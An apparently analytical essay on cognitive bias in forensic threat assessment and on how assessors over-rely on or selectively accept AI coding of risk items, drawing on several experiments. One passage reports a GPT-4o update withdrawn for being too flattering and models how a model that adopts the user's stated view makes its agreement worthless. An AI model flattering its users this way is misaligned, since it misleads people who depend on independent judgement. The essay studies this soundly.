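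Confirmation bias can also affect when an assessor stops reading, which is harder to notice because stopping feels like being finished. Suppose four documents remain, each equally likely to suggest danger or harmlessness. If she reads until one supports her view, she has a 94% chance of finding support (1 − 0.5⁴), whichever view she holds. Her conclusion can therefore be worthless even if she reads each document fairly.

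Finally, structured professional judgement leaves the overall judgement to her. After coding the same three warning behaviours as present, she could describe Mr Z as an ill man with no weapons who was venting about his divorce, or as a man whose stated targets grew overnight from "the city" to every Ivy League school. Acklin and colleagues didn't ask the experts how they would manage the case, so we don't know whether they would have agreed at this step.

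Confirmation bias may have only a small effect at each point. If a belief multiplied the odds of seeing danger by 1.3 (an invented figure) at each of the five points, the odds would rise by a factor of 3.7. A case that deserved a 50% rating would end up at 79%, though no single step would look unreasonable.

### What the two experts' disagreements show

The two experts who coded Mr Z's file disagreed on items 4 and 7, and the guide's wording allowed for disagreement on both.

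Item 4 is called "dependence on the virtual community", but its definition covers any use of the internet for "virtual interaction" or "virtual learning" and lists emails and posts as examples. Expert 2 coded the item "present", which fits those examples. Expert 1 coded it "absent" because Mr Z only sent messages out. That coding fits the item's name and arguably the word "interaction".

Item 7 concerns "the historic failure to form lasting sexually intimate relationships". Expert 2 coded the failure as absent because of Mr Z's four marriages, but her note that he couldn't form long-lasting relationships nearly matches the definition. Expert 1's "present" therefore seems the better code. Still, the last marriage had run for about seven years when his wife filed for divorce. The guide doesn't define "lasting", and someone could reasonably argue that seven years is enough.

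Each expert was more severe than the other on one of the two items, which looks more like two people reading loose definitions differently than like bias. If Expert 1 had believed from the start that Mr Z was dangerous, and Expert 2 that he was harmless, we would expect Expert 1's codes to be more severe on both items. The codes are not evidence that either expert was biased, but two items are too few to rule bias out.

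The disagreements do show that an assessor with a theory could have coded either item to fit it and defended her choice from the guide. To find out whether assessors actually do this, researchers have to give them the same file but different starting points.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offender files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the defence and others for the prosecution. Real trials can't settle whether the side that retains experts biases them because, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, lawyers deliberately look for experts who are likely to support their side.

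The experts scored each offender on two well-known risk instruments. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who thought the defence had hired them.

*Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports that the effect was stronger on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which evaluators must judge, for example, whether a person is "glib". On the Static-99R, which requires less judgment, the difference was statistically significant for only one of four offenders. If the same pattern holds for the TRAP-18, bias should have little effect on how experts code a directly communicated threat and much more on how they code changes in thinking and emotion. Nobody seems to have tested this on the TRAP-18.

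The size of the bias can matter in court. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a PCL-R score of 30 or more is the usual danger zone, so a six-point difference could determine whether a person falls within it.

However, the experiment gave the experts an employer rather than a theory about the case. They were being paid, and the researchers had hinted at more work if the consultation went well, so some of their lean toward the side that hired them may reflect a wish to please rather than confirmation bias in the strict sense. Threat assessors don't usually work for one side of a trial, but they may feel similar pressure from a headteacher who wants a pupil back in class or a commander who wants a man removed.

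According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie also stressed that not every expert's scores were biased. This makes it easy for an individual expert to deny bias, because if she scored an offender at 28 for the prosecution, she can't know what she would have scored him for the defence.

Murrie and his colleague Marcus Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. When the participants were asked who was most prone to the bias, those in public jobs named private practitioners, and older and younger experts named each other. "Basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them," Murrie told Pacific Standard. This is Murrie's recollection rather than a count, but it suggests that asking assessors whether they are biased is a poor way to find out.

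Bias can also enter after the scoring. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a 2014 survey of 109 experts who evaluate people under laws on sexually violent predators. The experts reported and interpreted Static-99R scores differently depending on which side they worked for. So two experts could agree on every item and still give a court different impressions of the same man. Because this was a survey, lawyers' choice of experts may explain some of the difference.

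*A General Model of Cognitive Bias in Human Judgment and Systematic Review* (Neal, Lienert and colleagues, 2022) presents the first systematic review of bias in forensic mental health. Most studies in this field look for biasing effects, and few describe effective ways to reduce them. An assessor who accepts that she may be biased therefore has little research to guide her in correcting for it.

### Trusting a machine when it agrees

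An assessor's initial opinion of a case can determine how she treats a machine's coding of it. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with one's prior view. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM* warns clinicians against accepting AI output uncritically when it fits their intuition and against rejecting it without proper thought when it doesn't.

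*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) tested for this bias in a field close to forensic assessment. Mental health professionals and psychology students saw a mock AI's recommendations on how to diagnose and triage patients. They trusted and accepted a recommendation more when it matched their own first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that contradicted their diagnosis. An expert with this scepticism would be less likely to accept a wrong code from an AI, but also less likely to let a correct one change her mind.

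Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, ran a similar experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI recommended one of them. In the robbery, for instance, one place was near the motorway, which officers had said in earlier interviews was how such robbers nearly always escape. This is how far the officers trusted the advice, on a scale from 1 to 7:

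| | Advice without an explanation | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clashed with officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matched officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

After adjustment, officers trusted advice about 0.38 points more when it matched their own judgment. Explanations made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow AI advice that confirms what they already thought, rather than trusting AI blindly.

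The evidence that officers are more likely to follow AI advice that matches their own judgment is weaker than the evidence that they trust it more. Each extra point of trust went with 27% higher odds of following the advice, and that estimate only just reached statistical significance. If matching advice affected officers' choices only through trust, the 0.38-point rise in trust would raise those odds by about 10%. Selten and colleagues also ran a group that saw no AI recommendation, which might have shown how many officers would have chosen the motorway without the AI's advice. They left that group out of the analysis because it couldn't test their hypotheses.

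The groups were also imbalanced. Among officers who saw no explanation, those with matching advice reported more trust in technology generally, by just under 0.6 points at most. The gap in their trust in the advice was 0.53 points. Selten and colleagues suggest that the advice may have changed how officers felt about technology. That is possible, but the imbalance may also account for part of the result.

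A more basic difficulty is that it can be sensible to trust a machine more when it agrees with you. In the earlier example of an assessor with 80% accuracy and a machine with 85%, their shared code is right 96% of the time when they agree (68 of 71), but the machine is right in only 59% of their disagreements. The assessor should therefore trust the machine more when it agrees with her, and perhaps a Dutch police officer who knows how robbers escape should too.

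Experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), which Selten and colleagues cite, avoid this difficulty by using a prior view that has no value as evidence. Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a tendency that knowledge of the job can't justify. The results did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice, so people seem to be selective in this way about advice generally.

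In threat assessment, an assessor who thinks of terrorists as belonging to one religion may accept a machine's code of "present" more readily for a man of that religion than for a white separatist with the same evidence in his file. An accurate machine wouldn't prevent this, because the unfairness would come from which codes she chose to check.

Agreement is most damaging when the expert and the AI are both wrong. Rosenbacke (2025) calls this "false confirmation". *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* tested for it in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They leaned towards the AI's advice when it mirrored their own flawed estimate. Time pressure seemed to weaken the effect, although haste is usually blamed for this sort of mistake. The sample is small, so this second result may well not replicate.

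Justifications don't reliably break the pattern. They had no clear effect on the Dutch officers, and *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of AI in predictive policing, found that explanations combining text and pictures raised retired officers' trust but didn't improve their decisions.

### Getting one's own theory back

The value of an AI's agreement with an assessor depends on the AI having reached its answer independently. The assessor can unknowingly remove that independence by how she asks.

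An AI asked "Which facts suggest that Mr Z was preparing an attack?" will list facts that suggest it. The reply may be accurate and still mislead, because the expert didn't ask for facts that suggest otherwise. A line added to the instructions can have the same effect less visibly, as in Lin's work on depression ratings. Practitioners already make broader requests. According to Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, psychologists use AI to generate case conceptualisations, which are theories of what is driving a patient's problems. If a psychologist describes her patient in terms of her own theory, the answer will probably repeat much of it.

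Confirmation bias can also enter when an assessor reruns a request until she gets the code she expects. ChatGPT-4o coded item 4 as present in three of its five runs. If that is its true rate, an assessor who expects "present" will get it within three attempts 94% of the time, and one who expects "absent" will get it 78% of the time. Either could truthfully write that the AI had confirmed her coding.

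Acklin and colleagues came close to confirmation bias when they reworded item 3 and got the experts' answer, though the correction was fair because the original code was plainly wrong. But an assessor who rewords her question whenever she dislikes the AI's answer will remove correct answers that contradict her view along with the errors.

Language models also tend to agree with opinions that their users express. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a later version of the model in the TRAP-18 study, because it had become too flattering and agreeable. Suppose an assessor is 70% sure that an item is present and tells the machine so. The machine codes 85% of items correctly when nobody has influenced it, whether the right code is "present" or "absent". Let *s* be the chance that it gives up its own answer for hers when the two differ. If it then replies "present", her odds should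 change like this:

new odds = old odds × (0.85 + 0.15*s*) / (0.15 + 0.85*s*)

| Chance that the machine gives way (*s*) | How sure she should be if it agrees | How sure she should be if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 29% |
| 1 | 70% | It never disagrees |

The machine's agreement is worth less as *s* rises, and it adds no information if the machine always adopts her view. Disagreement is still worth as much as before, because a machine biased towards her view that outputs "absent" must have reached that answer independently. Selective adherence leads her to welcome agreement that may be worth little and dismiss the disagreement that ought to worry her.

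Nobody appears to have measured *s* for threat assessment files. It probably varies with the model and with how firmly the assessor states her view. Acklin and colleagues mention that newer versions of ChatGPT can remember a user's earlier instructions and questions. An opinion the assessor expressed about one case might then affect the coding of the next, even if her new request is neutral.

### Can a machine reduce the bias instead?

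Acklin and colleagues hope for the opposite effect, with the machine bringing up facts that challenge the assessor's theory. The idea has merit because a machine has no fee or reputation at stake and can search a long file for contrary evidence in seconds. An assessor who is sure of her view will rarely spend an afternoon looking for reasons to abandon it, so making the search so quick could matter a lot.

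Their own published output only partly supports the claim that ChatGPT-4o brings up facts that count against a coding. It acknowledged contrary evidence for four of the nine items it marked as absent. For example, it noted that Mr Z held conspiracy beliefs before concluding that no ideology framed his case. It offered no contrary facts for the nine items it marked as present. Its entry on leakage describes his emails as communicating an intent to harm but omits that he told the FBI several times that he had no such intent. He might have been lying, and the experts also coded leakage as present, but the entry should still have mentioned his denials.

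In fairness, the prompt asked for evidence and a justification, but not for evidence against each code. Acklin and colleagues propose programming the AI to analyse alternative hypotheses, which would be a better test. However, they recommend "disconfirmatory evidence for the alternate hypothesis". Taken literally, this means evidence against the alternative, which would strengthen the theory the assessor already favours. Presumably they want evidence against the assessor's theory as well.

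The assessor may also not accept a contrary fact once it is found. Acklin and colleagues cite Bashkirova and Krpan on this point, but their finding is discouraging, because practitioners favoured the AI's suggestions when these mirrored their own beliefs. Bashkirova and Krpan say that using a debiased AI to counteract practitioners' biases needs more research. A quoted passage from the file may be harder to dismiss than a bare recommendation, so the AI might do better by pointing to evidence than by announcing a different code, though this hasn't been tested.

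An experiment could test whether listing the facts against a view reduces confirmation bias. Assessors would all code the same file, but half would read that colleagues considered the man harmless and half that they considered him dangerous. Some assessors in each half would also receive a machine's list of facts against their colleagues' view. If the list works, the two halves' codes should differ less among assessors who received it. The researchers would need agreed reference codes, because the difference would also shrink if the list led everyone to the same wrong code.

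Such a test would need many assessors. Suppose the label alone raised the share of assessors coding an item as present from 40% to 60%, and the machine's list halved that 20-point gap. If each person coded one case, the researchers would need about 760 assessors in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If each person coded several cases, the test would need fewer people, but probably still more trained threat assessors than any of the published studies has recruited.

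## How much do dual-process accounts explain?

An assessor who accepts a machine's wrong code and one who reads a file to fit her own theory both settle on an early answer and fail to test it. Dual-process accounts explain this by distinguishing fast, effortless reasoning from slow, effortful reasoning. They give a plausible description of deference to the machine, but most of their predictions also follow from the simpler idea that people skip checks that don't seem worth the effort. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation on threat assessors, and the most relevant experiments used puzzles.

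### A fast answer and an optional check

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the distinction famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 produces answers quickly and automatically, with no feeling of effort. System 2 is slow and takes effort, as when someone multiplies 17 by 24.

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a more careful version of the dual-process account. In their default-interventionist model, fast reasoning supplies a default answer, which slow reasoning may change. Other theorists think both kinds of reasoning run at once and compete. Evans and Stanovich have also dropped the names System 1 and System 2, because fast reasoning comes from many processes in the brain rather than one system.

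Dual-process accounts define slow reasoning as reasoning that needs working memory, the limited capacity to hold things in mind, and that lets a person suppose something without believing it. Such reasoning is typically slow, but it doesn't have to be. An assessor who questions the code "absent" for pathway behaviour needs both abilities. She supposes that the man is preparing an attack, works out what the file would then contain, and looks for it.

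The account concerns answers that arise in a person's own mind, so applying it to machine coding takes an extra assumption, that the machine's code can serve as the default. Let *q* be the chance that slow reasoning steps in when a code is wrong, and *r* the chance that it then finds the error. Then:

share of wrong codes accepted = 1 − *q* × *r*

If an assessor examines half the wrong codes and catches the error in 80% of those, she accepts 60% of the wrong codes. If a deadline halves the share she examines, she accepts 80%. Fatigue should have a similar effect if it reduces her working memory or her will to use it.

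A fluent justification should also lower *q*, because nothing in it prompts her to look again. If she codes the item before seeing the machine's code, a disagreement between the two codes may set off slow reasoning. If she sees the machine's code first, she may never form an answer of her own for it to conflict with. Confirmation bias fits the same scheme, except that the default is her prior belief.

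Acklin and colleagues cite Kahneman's book in support of their warning against depending too much on AI, but their study didn't test it.

### When a fast answer deserves trust

Some fast answers are excellent. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Interviewers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

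Kahneman had seen the opposite as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he got to know each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate. He called this the "illusion of validity".

Klein and Kahneman came from rival schools. Klein had spent his career studying the successes of experts, and Kahneman had studied their mistakes. They agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to make prediction possible and the professional has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. How confident she feels is not a reliable guide to whether her intuition deserves trust.

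Targeted violence may partly meet the condition of regularity, since attackers often plan and often tell somebody. Assessors have a much poorer opportunity to learn. Suppose an assessor handles 100 cases a year, one of which would end in an attack if nobody acted, and her team prevents four attacks out of five. In five years she will see 500 cases and, on average, one attack. The four people her team stopped will look just like the 495 who were never going to attack. If she had thought all 500 were harmless, she would seem to have been right 499 times.

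Coding is a more hopeful case than forecasting because feedback can come sooner. If an assessor misreads the definition of leakage, a colleague can correct her that afternoon, without waiting for an attack. Colleagues could also show her which machine codes tend to be wrong. Without such feedback, her intuition that a machine's code "looks right" goes uncorrected, and she may feel surer of it each year.

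### A third system

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School think two systems are no longer enough. Their January 2026 preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, adds a System 3, which is reasoning that an AI carries out outside the brain. A person can use it for "cognitive offloading", handing over part of a task while still judging the result, or fall into "cognitive surrender", adopting the AI's answer as her own with little or no scrutiny.

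They tested this in three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants solved seven such puzzles and could ask ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for help when it was available. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

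In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the AI and 238 could use it. Those who could use it did so on just over half the puzzles. Having consulted it, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time. The third experiment, with 450 people, added money and feedback for some of them. They earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. These are the shares of puzzles that people solved:

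| | Without AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The columns for right and wrong AI answers include puzzles on which the person never opened the chat. Across all the experiments (1,372 people), people who consulted the AI when it was wrong accepted its answer in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave classed as surrender. In another 19.7%, people rejected the AI's answer and found the right one, which Shaw and Nave counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

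The randomisation makes the effect on accuracy convincing, but the 79.8% and 73.2% figures greatly overstate how far the AI changed people's minds. The AI's wrong answer was always the one people tend to think of themselves, and people without AI got more than half the puzzles wrong. In the first experiment, wrong AI answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles. If the whole loss fell on the 52.8% of puzzles where people consulted the AI, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. So in 100 consultations with a wrong AI, people gave its answer about 80 times but lost a right answer because of it only about 27 times.

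"Surrender" also describes a state of mind, but Shaw and Nave inferred it from the final answer. Their measure counts both someone who read the AI's explanation twice, tried the sum and was persuaded, and someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. An assessor who made the first mistake would need a better grasp of the definitions, while one who made the second would need to check more.

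Having access to the AI raised people's confidence by 11.7 points, to 77%. Average accuracy also rose, by about 5.5 points, because the AI was right half the time, so some of the added confidence was justified. More worryingly, people's confidence didn't fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers. An assessor who has accepted several bad codes may therefore report the case as firmly as if she had checked them.

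### What the clock and the money did

The second experiment, with 485 people, tested the prediction about time pressure. With a 30-second countdown, people followed wrong AI answers in 72.3% of consultations, compared with 74.6% without one. They followed right answers in 67.4% of consultations with the countdown and 80.3% without it. If haste made people accept whatever the AI gave them, as the simple account predicts, both figures should have risen under the countdown.

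Timeouts may have hidden some of the effect, because people who ran out of time submitted no answer and so could not follow the AI's. In their pooled analysis, Shaw and Nave did find that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to the AI's answer rather than successfully rejecting it, though the plausible range runs from almost no change to nearly ten times. Under the countdown, 6.2% of people who had consulted the AI when it was wrong rejected its answer and solved the puzzle, while 13.8% rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong.

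Those failures suggest that time pressure lowered *r* as well as, or instead of, *q*. Some people did step in but couldn't find the right answer before time ran out. A rushed assessor might sense that something is wrong with a code but have no time to find the page that contradicts it. Giving her another half hour might help, but telling her to be more critical wouldn't help much.

Reward and feedback had a clearer effect. The share of wrong AI answers that people rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and they followed right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than more suspicious of the AI in general. Part of the improvement came from people solving more puzzles correctly on their own, since accuracy without AI also rose by about 22 points. Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback together, so their effects can't be separated.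 If the feedback caused the improvement, threat assessors would benefit least, because they seldom learn the right answer, let alone immediately.

Critics doubt that any of this requires a third system. Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote his commentary with help from the language model Claude, objects that Shaw and Nave never show their theory predicts anything automation bias doesn't. He also points out that the theory includes an "autopilot" route, in which a person passes a question to the AI without thinking at all, but the puzzles were designed to provoke a first thought. Both objections hold up against the preprint, and Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the puzzles capture only one form of thinking.

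In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) also see significant challenges for the theory and prefer a framework they call System 0. Chiriatti and several of his co-authors introduced that framework in 2024, so they are criticizing a competitor to their own work. The dispute is partly about what to call the AI's role, which doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

### Do the two kinds of reasoning hold together?

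David Melnikoff and John Bargh raised a more basic objection in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), arguing that the features on the usual lists don't reliably go together. A process can be fast but intentional, or slow but largely outside awareness. An experienced assessor who recognises a directly communicated threat at a glance is reasoning fast, but she is looking for threats on purpose and can explain her code, so it isn't obvious which system she is using.

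Evans and Stanovich had already accepted much of this. They agree that the features often don't occur together, but reply that this refutes only a theory that makes every feature part of the definition. Their definition keeps only working memory and supposition, and they treat the other features as common but not essential. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to use. A supervisor who sees that an assessor spent an hour on a file can't tell from the time alone whether she reasoned in the demanding sense.

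The reply also failed to convince some psychologists that there are two kinds of reasoning. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, argues that their model ends up much like the single-process theory they oppose, in which people use one kind of reasoning with varying thoroughness. The difference hardly matters for coding, because an assessor who examines a code more thoroughly should find more errors under either theory.

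Experiments by Wim De Neys and his colleagues challenge the idea that fast reasoning makes the mistakes and slow reasoning corrects them. They asked people to answer a reasoning problem immediately, under a short deadline and while remembering something else, and then let them think it over. Many of those who ended with the right answer had given it straight away. Evans and Stanovich also list as a fallacy the idea that fast reasoning is always to blame for bias. The experiments mean that an expert's first reaction against a machine's code may have some value, and that she could wrongly abandon it after more thought.

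Slow reasoning can also make a prior belief harder to shift. In a 2017 study, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans a table of invented results. People who were good with numbers read the table more accurately when it was about a skin cream. When the same numbers were about gun control, the people best with numbers were also the most divided by their politics, apparently because they worked hardest on results they disliked. Attempts to repeat this have had mixed success, so it is uncertain whether skill makes the bias worse.

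A threat assessor has many opportunities to do the same. If she thinks Mr Z is harmless and the machine codes his history of criminal violence as present, she may study the definition for twenty minutes and correctly conclude that a simple assault doesn't qualify. If the machine had coded the item as absent, she might have accepted that in seconds. Her reasoning about the code was slow, careful and sound, but she chose which codes to examine this carefully based on her belief about Mr Z. This is selective adherence, and a rule that only made her think longer wouldn't necessarily remove it.

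### Deference as a saving of effort

Perhaps people defer to AI because it is worthwhile. Shaw and Nave concede that cognitive surrender can be sensible, or even the best policy, when the machine is better at the task. Under this explanation, an assessor who skips a check has judged, perhaps roughly, that it would take more time and effort than it is worth, so skipping it isn't a failure to reason.

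Her sum is easy to write down. Let *e* be the chance that a code is wrong, *r* the chance that checking finds the error, *L* the harm an uncorrected error would do, and *c* the cost of the check. She should check when:

*e* × *r* × *L* > *c*

If 5% of codes are wrong, and an expert takes ten minutes to check each code and always finds the error, she spends an average of 200 minutes for each error she corrects. That isn't worth the time for a distal characteristic that would change nothing about the case, but it is for the only warning behaviour in a file, where an error could leave a planned attack unexamined. An expert who wanted to save effort sensibly would therefore check the codes that could change the recommendation and accept many of the others unchecked.

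This makes deference look better than the word "surrender" suggests, but the calculation is only as accurate as the assessor's estimate of *e*. Shaw and Nave's participants didn't know that the AI was set to be wrong half the time. Those who believed it was nearly always right may have been sensible to follow it and feel confident. Threat assessors face the same problem for longer, because without feedback a bad estimate can last for years.

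A tendency to save effort explains much of what dual-process accounts explain. Both predict that people will defer more when they are tired, short of time or faced with laborious checking, and less when errors have serious consequences. The rise in rejections after Shaw and Nave introduced money and feedback therefore fits either explanation.

The explanations lead to different predictions when checking the machine's code takes no extra effort. Suppose every assessor has to spend ten minutes reading the relevant pages and the item's definition, and can't finish early. Half see the machine's code before reading and half see it afterwards, and some of the codes are wrong. Assessors who defer only to save effort have little left to save, so the order should hardly matter. But if the machine's code acts as a default, those who see it first should accept more of the wrong codes.

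| Change in the experiment | If the machine's code acts as a default | If people are saving effort |
|---|---|---|
| Less time | More wrong codes accepted | More wrong codes accepted |
| Errors cost more | Fewer accepted | Fewer accepted |
| Machine's code comes first, but everyone must read the evidence | More accepted | Little or no change |

Assessors who are required to read a page can still look at it without paying attention, so the researchers would have to ask everyone afterwards what the pages contained. If those who saw the code first remembered the contrary facts as well as the others did and still accepted more wrong codes, effort-saving would be a poor explanation. If they remembered fewer of those facts, seeing the code may have led them to stop paying attention, and the two explanations would remain hard to separate.

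A test of System 3 would instead need to compare how far people defer to the same code and justification when credited to an AI and when credited to an equally reliable colleague. If they defer equally to both, ordinary advice-taking explains the result without a separate artificial system. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, which is a small piece of evidence for the advice-taking explanation. However, they were identifying aircraft from a picture, and their adviser gave no fluent paragraph of reasons.

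## Which safeguards have been tested, and do they work?

A team can change what its assessors see first, what they have to write down and what the machine shows them, though not how much effort they are willing to spend. Researchers have tested many such safeguards, mostly on students and members of the public. Making people think before they see a machine's answer reduces over-reliance, but many still abandon a right answer when the machine gives a wrong one. Analysis of competing hypotheses, a well-known safeguard against confirmation bias, has mostly been ineffective in tests with intelligence analysts. Researchers don't seem to have published any experiments testing these safeguards on threat assessors.

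### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An assessor who codes an item before seeing the machine's code can't be anchored by it, and she has her own code to compare it with. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain. Each read three criminal cases, with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Half gave their own rating, then saw the verdict of a supposed AI and could confirm or change their rating. The other half saw the AI's verdict first. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

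On the third case, where the AI's verdict was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing it gave the rating that the statements supported, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. After the first group saw the verdict, only 43.2% of them gave the right final answer. In the other group, 34.2% were right after confirming or changing the verdict, which was not significantly different from the first group's 43.2%.

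Few people adopted the AI's error outright. Of the 74 who judged first, 32 ended with the right rating and 10 with the AI's. There were only three options, so the other 32 must have ended on "medium". Similarly, a threat assessor might correctly code pathway behaviour as present, see that the AI coded it "absent", and change the code to "unknown". That is better than "absent", because it calls for more questions, but it may still delay active management.

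A second experiment by Agudo and colleagues, with 260 people and nine easier cases, gave the same result. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, and people who had already seen the AI's wrong verdict put it at 28. But once both groups had seen the AI's verdicts, 31.3% of those who judged first were right on all three cases that the AI got wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others. The dermatologists who used CORA also answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

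Judging before seeing the machine's answer therefore protects the assessor's first judgement much better than the final one. The record this leaves may be a more lasting benefit, because a colleague can see that the assessor changed "present" to "unknown" and ask why. A major drawback is that an assessor who codes everything herself first saves no time by using a machine.

### Forcing a pause

A cognitive forcing function is a step built into a task to interrupt a quick answer and make the person think. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing functions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which was right about 75% of the meals, offered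 suggestions with explanations.

In the forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. In two simpler designs the suggestion and explanation appeared at once, in one case with a statement of how confident the AI was. These are the results for the high-carbohydrate ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
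|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the simpler designs did slightly worse than if they had picked an ingredient from the list at random. Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no AI did far better.

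In the last row, the forcing designs improved accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong. That should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, but it rose by only one. People using these designs must therefore have done about five points worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. These are rough estimates from adjusted averages, but they suggest that forcing made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. That has little benefit if all errors are equally bad, but it could be worthwhile in threat assessment, where missing a warning behaviour is usually worse than checking one that isn't there.

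Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so making people wait briefly may work about as well as making them answer first on a task this small. But a 30-second wait wouldn't give an assessor time to find a contradictory passage in a long file. She would need a pause at the item that matters, with the relevant pages open.

Buçinca and colleagues also warn that people dislike the designs that help them most. Participants who trusted and liked a design less tended to resist the AI's errors better. But the average rating for wanting to use the system was 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without it, which wasn't a significant difference. Participants did rate the forcing designs as more complex. Dislike might matter more for an assessor who has to make the same pause 18 times per file, every working day.

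The benefit may also depend on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. People high in this trait gained more on the stricter measure, which also required choosing the best replacement ingredient. Gains in finding the ingredient itself were similar, from 8% to 29% for people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% for those low in it. These results are weak support for picking only assessors who enjoy effortful thinking.

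### Why an explanation can make things worse

An explanation is meant to help the assessor find the machine's coding errors. This works if she examines it and if wrong codes come with visibly worse explanations than right ones, but a language model can justify a wrong code just as fluently. An assessor who doesn't check the explanation against the file learns only that one exists, and Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. She then becomes more willing to accept every code, right or wrong.

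Suppose an assessor accepts 70% of a machine's correct codes and 50% of its wrong ones, and fluent justifications raise both figures by 15 percentage points. If the machine gets 85 of 100 codes right, she will accept about 13 more correct codes and two more wrong ones. Her accuracy may well go up, and a team that looks only at accuracy will conclude that the justifications are working. But if one of the two extra errors is a missed warning behaviour, it may do more harm than the extra correct codes do good.

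Sunnie Kim and colleagues found this pattern with language models in a 2025 experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A justification that conflicts with the item's definition, as ChatGPT-4o's did for item 3 in Mr Z's case, might also reduce reliance on a wrong answer.

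Citing sources doesn't always prevent over-reliance either, since the dermatologists usually followed CORA's wrong answer when they thought a source supported it. For threat assessment, the safest explanation is probably a quotation from the file with its page number, because the assessor can quickly check it and read it in context.

Confidence displays have a weaker record. Buçinca and colleagues displayed a confidence figure only when the AI was unsure, which should have prompted people to look again, but it made no significant difference. A confidence figure also has to be accurate to be useful. If an AI marks its TRAP-18 codes as "90% confident", about nine in ten should be right, and a team would need many coded files to check this.

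### Warnings and practice with failures

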